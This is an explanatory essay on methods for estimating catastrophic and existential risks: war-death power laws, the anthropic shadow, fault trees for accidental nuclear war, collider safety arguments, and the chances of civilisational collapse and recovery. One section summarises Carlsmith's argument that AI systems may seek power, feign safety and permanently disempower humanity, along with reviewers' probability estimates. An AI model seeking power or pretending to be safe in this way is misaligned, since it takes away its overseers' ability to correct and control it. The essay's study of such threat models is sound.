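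That doesn't address the separate objection that they put wars between states, civil wars and killings by dictatorships into one distribution. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, followed deaths year by year in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Very large civil wars tended to wind down, while wars between states had a persistent risk of escalating. If so, fitting a single tail to all of them probably overstates how large civil wars can grow and may understate the danger from wars between states.

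Clauset and colleagues report that the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 follow a power law above 7,061 battle deaths, with the chance that a war exceeds x battle deaths proportional to x^−0.53. The present world population is nearly 500 times the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War, the largest of these wars.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated this way for biological weapons and called the method "naive". Using a power law for war deaths with an exponent of −0.41, starting at a single death, they found that 1 in 10,000 wars would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that bioweapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars this deadly, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives a 5 in 10 million chance of extinction from bioweapons each year. Under the power law from Clauset and colleagues,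 about 1 in 2,500 wars would kill more than 5 billion people, four times as many, and moving the exponent by one standard error in either direction gives a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6,500. A bigger problem than statistical error is that almost all the wars behind these fits involved no weapon that could kill billions of people, and the chance of such a war now depends on arsenals that the fits leave out.

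The same heavy tail makes it hard to tell whether war has become less dangerous. Cirillo and Taleb find that conflicts killing more than 5 million people have come about 93 years apart on average, with wide variation. The "long peace" since 1945 is therefore weak evidence for the real decline in violence that Steven Pinker and others see in it. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the modern data, finding that the peace would have to last nearly 100 more years to rule out luck.

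### The anthropic shadow

No record that people can study, however long, includes human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies are therefore too low for events that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 planets with people to study the rocks, and only 50 of those, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, so the record understates it by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events, and for events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence"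 in estimates from history. The problem most affects hazards known mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes. Astronomers can look for asteroids directly, which avoids much of the problem.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out some of the evidence. If large eruptions were common, humanity probably wouldn't have lasted this long, so its survival is a reason to think they are rare.

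Suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption. They are deciding whether the chance of an eruption per period is 50% or 1 in 11, and each eruption again has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 0.14% at the high rate and 39% at the low rate, so survival favours the low rate by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the high rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Combining these gives odds of about 72 to 1 for the low rate, exactly the odds somebody would get by counting one eruption in 11 periods and ignoring survival.

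The two effects cancel because, for a given number of eruptions, the chance of surviving them doesn't depend on the eruption rate. Thomas calls the 5.5-fold correction a case of base-rate neglect. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argues against the correction, though its author reports being extremely uncertain.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that people could never have observed their own extinction, so their survival is no evidence about the risk. Thomas answers with the example of a Martian who watches Earth from safety. The Martian could have seen humanity die out but didn't, which is clearly evidence that the rate of extinction-level catastrophes is low. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence, and it is hard to see why that evidence should be weaker for the human. This argument seems right, although Thomas admits that it depends on contested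 views about what people can learn from the mere fact of who they are.

The dispute has practical consequences for events that would leave no survivors. Some physicists have argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reject this use of Earth's survival. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by using the Earth's late formation. If such catastrophes were common, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early. On Thomas's account, this method implies that the catastrophes are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart, at 95% confidence, while survival alone gives 4.5 billion.

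The anthropic shadow, even if it is real, hardly affects estimates of the probability of nuclear war based on the 81 years without one. If 98% of full-scale nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them, as Ord's figures suggest, correcting for the shadow would raise the estimate by at most about 2%.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument needs no record of disasters, and it can use numbers of people as well as years. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, a birth rank around 100 billion is a thousand times likelier under the smaller total, so early extinction becomes much more probable than you first thought. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses reasoning of this kind to put the annual risk of global catastrophe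 above 0.2%. The usual reply is that your existence is already evidence for a universe with more people, which cancels the shift, but *Apocalypse Now?* argues that this fails once one allows for the different ways observers could be spread through the universe. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* argues that the doomsday argument should raise our fear only of dangers that threaten civilisations everywhere, not of those that affect us alone. A more basic weakness of the argument as an estimation method is that it would give the same number whether the world had ten nuclear weapons or ten thousand, so it is little help in deciding what to do.

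### Long records and new dangers

Extrapolation works best for natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the zero-event method to the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. They concluded that the annual risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Humanity would have had about a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long at the lower of those risks, and about a 1 in a million chance at the higher. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000. These limits include natural dangers that nobody has thought of.

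Other evidence is consistent with the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues place on the extinction rate. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and the fossil record has 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Neither figure depends on humans having survived. An estimate that supervolcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years fits less well, but the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, left no clear sign that humanity nearly died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether the anthropic shadow affects their limits. In their simplest model, it raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The anthropic shadow could undermine the limits only if early humans had almost no chance of developing science much sooner than they did.

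The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Humanity's survival of ice ages and eruptions is no evidence about the risk of extinction from nuclear war, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how easily a new risk like this could exceed the limits. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 crisis at between one in three and even. If just 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, his lower figure would mean an extinction risk that year of about 1 in 3,000, more than four times even the cautious limit of 1 in 14,000.

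Newer technologies have a shorter record to extrapolate from. After ten years without a disaster, Laplace's rule still gives a risk of 1 in 12 for the next year. Nobody has made mirror life, so there are no years of observation, and the rule gives the average of its uniform prior, 1 in 2.

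## Breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying

In decomposition, a forecaster splits a catastrophe into the steps that would lead to it, estimates the probability of each step and combines the results. This allows the forecaster to use evidence from events that stopped short of catastrophe. For example, the historical record contains no nuclear wars, but it does contain many crises between nuclear powers and many false alarms in their warning systems.

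Some steps form a chain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes one in which a conventional conflict between two nuclear-armed states becomes a limited nuclear war and then an all-out one. An all-out war of this kind requires every step, so the probabilities multiply. With C for the conflict, L for limited nuclear war and W for all-out war,

P(C, L and W) = P(C) × P(L given C) × P(W given C and L)

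If the chance of a conflict is 10%, a fifth of such conflicts lead to limited nuclear war, and half of those wars become all-out, then multiplying gives a 1% chance of all-out nuclear war. Every factor after the first is conditional, so the forecaster has to estimate it as if the earlier steps had already happened. A forecaster who forgets this might use the overall chance of limited nuclear war, 2%, as the second factor, which counts the rarity of conflict twice and gives 0.1%.

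The probabilities of separate routes to the same outcome add instead. If one route has a 3% chance and another a 2% chance, the total is 5% minus the chance that both happen, which is tiny when the risks are small and independent. A fault tree combines both rules in a diagram with the catastrophe at the top. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate, which joins conditions that must all hold, and add at an OR gate, which joins alternatives. Hellman points out that this kind of risk analysis has made nuclear reactors and space systems safer. But while engineers can test a valve thousands of times, nobody can test a president's decision to launch that way.

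### From a crisis or a false alarm to nuclear war

Hellman's 2008 estimate, described earlier, multiplies four factors in a single chain that runs from a triggering event to a crisis, then to the first use of a nuclear weapon, and then to full-scale war. Hellman's course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains where the factors came from.

The three triggering events all concern Cuba. The United States placed missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the 1962 crisis. In the 1980s President Reagan threatened to blockade Cuba again, and later the United States planned missile defences in Eastern Europe. Including the last two is a matter of judgement, and the sample is tiny anyway. At 95% confidence, three events in 50 years are consistent with any true rate from about 1% to 18% a year, and one crisis from three events is consistent with almost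 any probability that a triggering event leads to a crisis. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) suggests that Hellman should have given ranges for these two factors, as he did for the last two.

People who took part in the 1962 crisis disagreed enormously about the chance of a first use of a weapon. Kennedy put the odds of war at one in three or more, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's estimate because Kennedy's advisers didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to whether there were battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. Using Bundy's 1% instead of Hellman's 10% as the lower end for this step would reduce the bottom of the final range from 0.02% to 0.002% a year.

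The final factor may count one danger twice. If Kennedy meant full-scale war, as his evacuation orders for White House families suggest, then the estimate before the last multiplication, 0.2% to 1% a year, is already the risk of such a war. Hellman applied the final factor anyway, to avoid looking alarmist. Hellman also calls the result a lower bound because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail. He compares it to the risk from living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. But leaving out other ways for deterrence to fail only guarantees a lower bound if the included factors aren't too high, and nobody knows whether they are.

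In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. They based the model on American procedures and assumed that Russia's are similar. A signal from one kind of sensor sets off a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor confirms it, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference, and if they have high confidence in the threat, they put the decision to the president in a Missile Attack Conference. Each year from 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. It is not known to have ever held an attack conference. The nearest Russian equivalent came in 1995, when warning systems identified a Norwegian scientific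 rocket as a possible submarine-launched missile.

In the fault tree, an OR gate joins three sources of false warning: an alarm that two kinds of sensor seem to confirm, an unconfirmed alarm that operators fail to resolve in time during a crisis, and a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a missile strike. AND gates then require that the warning reaches a leader and that the leader launches. The annual rate of war is

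x = Σ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

where xᵢ is how often warnings of type i arrive and the p's are the chances of passing each later step.

A simplified version of the branch for calm periods shows where the numbers come from. The American data average 0.86 threat assessment conferences a year. If Russia has as many, the two countries together have 1.7 a year, or about 63 over the model's 37 years. If none of these led to an attack conference, Laplace's rule gives a 1/65 chance that the next one will. The only known case that reached a leader's decision is the 1995 rocket. It did not lead to a launch, so the same rule gives a 1/3 chance that the next such case will. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and 1/3 gives 0.9% a year, close to the roughly 1% that calm periods contribute in the full model.

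Both of the later factors are estimated from counts of zero, so the result depends heavily on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, the same data give about 0.3%, a reduction of almost two thirds. Switching priors only halved the estimate in the last section, but here the prior affects two factors. The simplified version is also inconsistent, since it counts the rocket as a warning that reached a leader in one factor and ignores it in the other. Counting it in both would double the result.

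### Ranges in place of single values

Barrett and colleagues didn't settle on one value for each input. The annual chance of a crisis, for example, can be anything from 0 to 6% in their model, with 2% the most likely, and the crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. A computer drew 10,000 combinations of inputs and calculated the risk for each, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The resulting annual probability of war has a mean of 2%, a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. A second version, in which leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, has a mean of 1%, a median of 0.3% and a range of 0.001% to 5%. (The range of 0.001% to 7% quoted earlier runs from the bottom of the second version to the top of the first.)

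A single best guess for each input would hide how lopsided the resulting distribution is. The most likely values are at the very bottom of the range, but a long tail of high values raises the mean to more than twice the median. The mean is the better single probability for next year because it accounts for the high values, which might be true.

The simulation also shows which inputs deserve more research. The chance of nuclear terrorism is very uncertain but hardly affects the result, while the time leaders have to decide affects it a lot. Keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts gives leaders more time and lowers the model's median from 0.9% to 0.3%. This comparison is probably more useful than the 0.9% itself, since errors shared by both figures partly cancel.

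The draws are independent for most inputs, which can make the result misleading. For example, if Hellman's last two factors are each equally likely to be 10% or 50% and vary independently, their product averages 9%. If they are always high or low together, it averages 13%, because the product is 25% half the time and 1% the other half.

Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the 37 years without such a war. An annual risk above about 8% would have made that record less than 5% likely. Their mean of 2% is well below that threshold, but the top of their range, 7%, is only just below it. The chance of 37 years without such a war is about 7% at the top of the range and 72% at the median. Reweighting the simulated values to account for those years would therefore lower the top of the range, though the model already includes some of that evidence through the alarms that did not lead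 to war.

### Near misses

Baum and his co-authors tried to cover every route to nuclear war and ended up with 14 scenarios. In six of them a state knowingly strikes first, after a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis that escalates either on purpose or by accident. In the other eight it wrongly believes that somebody has already attacked it, because of a false alarm or because a nuclear weapon has gone off by accident, without authority or in the hands of terrorists. They write the total as

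λ = λT × PT + λF × PF

where λT and λF are the annual rates of real threats and of false beliefs in an attack, and PT and PF are the chances that each leads to a first strike.

All four numbers rise when tension is high, so multiplying their long-run averages underestimates the risk. Suppose the world is in crisis 2% of the time. In calm periods there are two false alarms a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to war. In a crisis, alarms arrive at ten times that rate, and each has a 1 in 100 chance. Multiplying the long-run averages of the alarm rate and the chance per alarm gives a 0.07% chance of war a year. Calculating the risk from calm and crisis periods separately and adding the two gives 0.42%, six times as much.

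Baum and colleagues give no probability because they think any figure would require too much guesswork. They instead list 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, in 1945. Turning the other 59 into a probability requires judging how close each came to war, and historians disagree about this. In some accounts of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine commander ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In others, the submarine was never close to firing. The list also covers the relatively open United States better than other countries, and a single crisis can belong to several scenarios.

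Counting more near misses raises the estimate, but less than proportionally. Suppose there have been k near misses in 81 years, all equally close, and no war. Near misses then happen at a rate of k/81 a year, and Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/(k + 2) chance of ending in war. Multiplying the two gives 0.4% a year for one near miss, 1.1% for 20 and 1.2% for 59. However long the list, the estimate stays below 1/81, which is about what Laplace's rule gave without any near misses. It levels off because a long list without a war is evidence that dangerous moments are common, but also that people are good at stopping them.

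How close the incidents came to war matters much more. If each of the 59 had a 5% chance of ending in war, the chance that none of them would was about 5%. Either most of them were less dangerous than that, or the world has been very lucky.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies the method to a danger with no comparable record. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises about what happens by 2070. They concern AI systems that can plan, understand what gaining power over people would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

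| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
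| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, though they don't determine it. He gives the third premise only 40% because ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and because a system will pretend to be safe only if it has particular incentives. He gives the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of control of the world, and disasters on that scale might lead governments to ban the systems responsible. But he expects companies and countries to compete, and he is pessimistic about international coordination.

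Carlsmith's total ranges from about 1% to about 40% depending on whether he uses low or high values for the premises, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he has in mind. Small disagreements about each premise compound when six are multiplied, so an average of 46% per premise gives a total of 1%, 61% gives 5% and 86% gives 40%. Drawing values from distributions narrows the range a little but misses some of the correlations between premises.

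In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. Raising the first premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 7.9%, and raising the second to 100% as well gives 9.9%. So expecting powerful AI sooner can't fully explain his revision. He must also have raised his probability for at least one of the last four premises, or become more worried about routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

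### What reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people, including philosophers and AI researchers, to review the argument. One put the probability of catastrophe at more than 77%. This reviewer used three steps rather than six, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and expected governments and companies to respond so incompetently that they would fail to solve even a fairly easy technical problem.

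A group of superforecasters who later reviewed the premises put the chance that all six are true at 1%. They gave 25% for the fourth premise, where Carlsmith gave 65%, and 5% for the fifth and 40% for the sixth. They and Carlsmith therefore disagree largely about whether people would contain the damage and how bad losing power to AI would be. Carlsmith has moved only slightly towards their view.

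The superforecasters' figures are inconsistent. The group gave 1% for the whole argument, but its figures for the last three premises alone multiply to 0.5%, and the first three can only lower that. Group figures can be inconsistent even if each individual's are consistent. But critics of long chains would predict that the product would be lower than the estimate for the whole argument, as it is here.

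Others have used Carlsmith's premises without adopting his numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) condenses the premises to four claims (some AI systems become capable enough, some of those develop goals that conflict with ours, some of those seek power, and humanity loses control) and uses these to organise the evidence. A group of forecasters with strong records discussed Carlsmith's text section by section, and most had at least read it before giving their own probabilities for AI risk.

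### The objection to many steps

People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps drives the product down. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". If someone never gives a step more than 90%, the product can't exceed about 35% for ten steps or about 12% for twenty, whatever the evidence.

People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the safeguards meant to prevent it have failed, and the remaining ones are probably worse than they look today. A forecaster who pictures today's governments dealing with that world will give the fifth premise too low a probability.

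Carlsmith takes these worries seriously but replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. People asked directly for the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity may picture one vivid story and forget that each part of it could fail. He made the estimate again with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated the premises as ways of avoiding disaster and got about a 95% chance of safety. As he admits, this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in the six premises and knew what answer they gave.

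Two reviewers objected that Carlsmith starts from what has to go wrong rather than what has to go right. If safety needs five successes and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of safety is 33%. Multiplying can therefore make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, depending on which one is broken into steps. A forecaster's probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 100%, so a forecaster can work through both framings and treat any gap as a sign of error. I see no general rule for which answer to trust when they conflict.

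The premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as a laboratory deploying a dangerous system by accident, or building one out of curiosity with no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Even that higher figure doesn't cover all existential risk from AI, because it excludes people using obedient AI to seize power.

### When the argument itself is wrong

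A model can include every route and still rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes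 from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The correction matters mostly for tiny probabilities. If a report's estimate is 10%, the same second term adds only about 0.0001 percentage points, before accounting for the slight fall in the first term.

Scientific work is probably flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

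Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists didn't yet know about radioactive heating, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another metric ones. If T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculation are good enough, then

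P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

since an arithmetic slip is equally likely whether or not the theory is right.

### Particle colliders

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used the record of cosmic ray collisions to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The physicists' argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

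Ord and colleagues say the argument did contain a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom objected that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than the safety report assumed. If Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow is right, the mistake was in their objection, not in the safety report. Either way, experts got something wrong about planetary safety, so the example still supports the general point.

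The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it would make black holes. The 2008 safety analysis by Giddings and Mangano found no significant risk, for three reasons. Any black holes it made would be so small that they should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made any that could do harm. If both arguments failed, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

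Ord and colleagues praise this design but ask how low the risk needs to be. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths means the probability of disaster has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume this without further argument, and conclude that the safety report shouldn't be treated as final.

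This is the weakest part of their case, because a flawed proof of safety doesn't make a machine dangerous. To destroy the Earth, the collider would have to make black holes, which would then have to survive, lose their charge and grow fast. If each of those four steps has a one in ten chance given that the report is wrong, the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 10,000, well below 0.15%. That still means about 65 expected deaths, and the estimate relies on the kind of multiplication that Yudkowsky distrusts. The collider has since run for years without destroying anything, but we would expect that whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

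A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster and the two risks cancel. They also apply the reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

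The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. In the one-in-a-billion example, two independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, would both fail only once in a million cases. If disaster then had a one in a thousand chance, the error term would shrink to one in a billion, no larger than the report's own figure. Real arguments are rarely that independent, because physicists who check each other's work learned the same physics. Ord and colleagues therefore also recommend that one team try to show the danger is real while another makes an objective assessment, and that the two teams criticise each other's work over several rounds.

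## From global catastrophe to extinction or permanent collapse

Most estimates of extinction from war, disease or AI include a factor for what happens after the initial disaster, and that factor can determine the result, as it did in the comparison of Ord's nuclear estimate with Pamlin and Armstrong's. Yet hardly anyone studies this step. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for the subject, and that governments have little reason to plan for a world in which their country probably no longer exists. Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, yet she reports spending only five to ten hours on whether people could live without industrial food, water and power, and two or three on radiation.

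The first thing to estimate is how many people die. Then come three conditional probabilities: that the survivors die out (d), that they live on but never rebuild an industrial society (s), and that they rebuild one that has lost humanity's potential anyway, for instance under a permanent dictatorship (v). Together they give

P(potential lost given catastrophe) = d + (1 − d) × [s + (1 − s) × v]

If d is 1%, s is 3% and v is 5%, the total is 8.8%, and extinction makes up only about a ninth of it. Someone could therefore be confident that humanity would survive a nuclear war and still think the war had a fair chance of being an existential catastrophe.

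### Rodriguez's three catastrophes

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez (2020) considers only d. She assumes that a catastrophe has caused food, water, power and government systems to fail everywhere for more than six months, and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation. She gives her answers in words such as "very unlikely". Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, quotes the probability ranges she attached to these words.

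| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | 10–30% |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

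A much smaller group could be genetically viable. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, and notes that 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases. A commenter on her post objects that biologists normally use the term for a population that can also withstand disasters and bad luck. Rodriguez sets her turning point far above the genetic minimum because she thinks failed harvests and natural shocks could wipe out a population of a few tens of thousands.

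Survivors would probably be scattered, which could leave each group too small to last. If the 800,000 survivors in Rodriguez's worst case lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. But she expects many bands to meet within a generation, because people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities.

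Scattering also protects humanity as a whole. If there are n groups, each with a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is q^n. For 800 groups of 1,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, that is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. For 80 groups of 10,000 people with the same 99% chance, it is 45%, but Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups that large. If each group's chance of dying out is 90%, her upper limit, the chance that all 80 die out falls to about 1 in 4,600.

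These results depend mostly on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others', as she acknowledges. Suppose there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group, such as a winter that outlasts everyone's food. The chance of extinction is then at least 5%, however many groups there are, and the 1 in 3,000 hardly matters. Her overall range of 10–30% is far above most of these results, presumably because she allows for shared failures and for mistakes in her own reasoning.

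### Food, cold and fighting

After a collapse, people would first live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez estimates that this would feed billions of people for a few months to a year, and expects violent competition until perhaps hundreds of millions or fewer remained. The supplies might last the survivors up to a decade, long enough to learn to farm. Between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers.

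The main evidence against Rodriguez's view comes from explorers. More than 100 fit, well-equipped men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia, because they lacked local knowledge about hunting. Rodriguez replies that survivors today would have written instructions, and she found most of the knowledge the explorers lacked in a popular survival handbook. But survivors would still have to learn skills such as seal hunting in practice, and she names the difficulty of doing so as her biggest uncertainty about the mildest case.

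Nuclear winter would make farming much harder. In the models she cites for a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5–10°C in the Southern, so farming could continue in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa. The cooling would last one to ten years. A commenter cites a later study that predicts 5 billion deaths out of 6.7 billion people, while researchers at Los Alamos expect much less cooling. Even in the worse of these forecasts, 1.7 billion people survive, so the disagreement affects the expected death toll much more than the risk of extinction.

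Fallout has a similar pattern. In a war using 10,000 megatons, about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land would receive a dose lethal to adults. Present American and Russian arsenals total about 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scales that share down to 7.5%.

Some readers find her too pessimistic. One argues that a pandemic that killed half of humanity would also halve the demand for food, and that the survivors could keep the better half of the farms and power stations running. Another points out that 800 million people is about the world population of 1750, and that survivors would have far better crops and more knowledge. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans without a breakdown in food production per survivor, but medieval farmers didn't depend on imported fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. Natural disasters also offer little guidance. Even in 1931, the deadliest year for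 natural disasters in the last century, they killed under 0.2% of humanity, and most people elsewhere carried on as usual.

Other readers think Rodriguez underestimates the danger. David Denkenberger, one of the experts she consulted, doesn't expect extinction even after a severe loss of sunlight, but considers the chance "non-negligible". Desperate people might eat the wild plants and animals that later hunter-gatherers would need, and if everybody shared too little food equally, everybody could starve. Rodriguez expects fighting to subside once there is enough for everyone. A commenter doubts this, because people also fight for revenge and out of ambition. On this view, a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one, because surviving groups might regain access to powerful weapons before they rebuild the institutions that restrain their use.

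These judgements can change a lot. Grilo combined Rodriguez's ranges with public forecasts of death tolls and got a 0.3% chance of extinction from a nuclear war this century. Part of that figure comes from drawing straight lines between her few data points, which gives even wars that kill less than a tenth of humanity some chance of causing extinction. Such wars account for 18% of the total. Grilo's later estimate, cited above under the forum name Vasco, is several million times lower.

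### Rebuilding industry

In a draft posted in 2022, Rodriguez considered the next step, whether survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would ever regain modern technology. She warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong.

Farming began independently in several regions once the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, so she expects people to reinvent it wherever the climate allows. The industrial revolution happened only once. This could mean that it required rare luck, or just that it spread before another could start independently. Some historians think Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrialising. She models the wait from farming to industry as random with an average of 10,000 years, which gives a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. If Britain industrialised unusually early, the average could be 90,000 years and the top of the range 280,000.

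Survivors would have an easier start in some respects, because they would inherit books, seed collections, engines to copy and large amounts of refined metal. But earlier generations have already used the most accessible coal and oil, and a society that rebuilt and collapsed again would leave its successors even less. Rodriguez guesses that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

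She then treats natural extinction as the only thing that could prevent recovery. Using the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year from the survival of the genus *Homo*, she puts the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. This estimate depends heavily on the limit used. At 1 in 87,000, the probable limit from the record of *Homo sapiens* alone, the chance of lasting 33,000 years is about 68%. Both are upper limits on the risk, so the real chance may be higher. The calculation also assumes that people who avoid extinction will eventually industrialise, which is most of what the draft set out to show.

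Rodriguez has since become less optimistic, mainly because of climate change. If warming made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, humanity might not recover for millennia, because temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to current levels.

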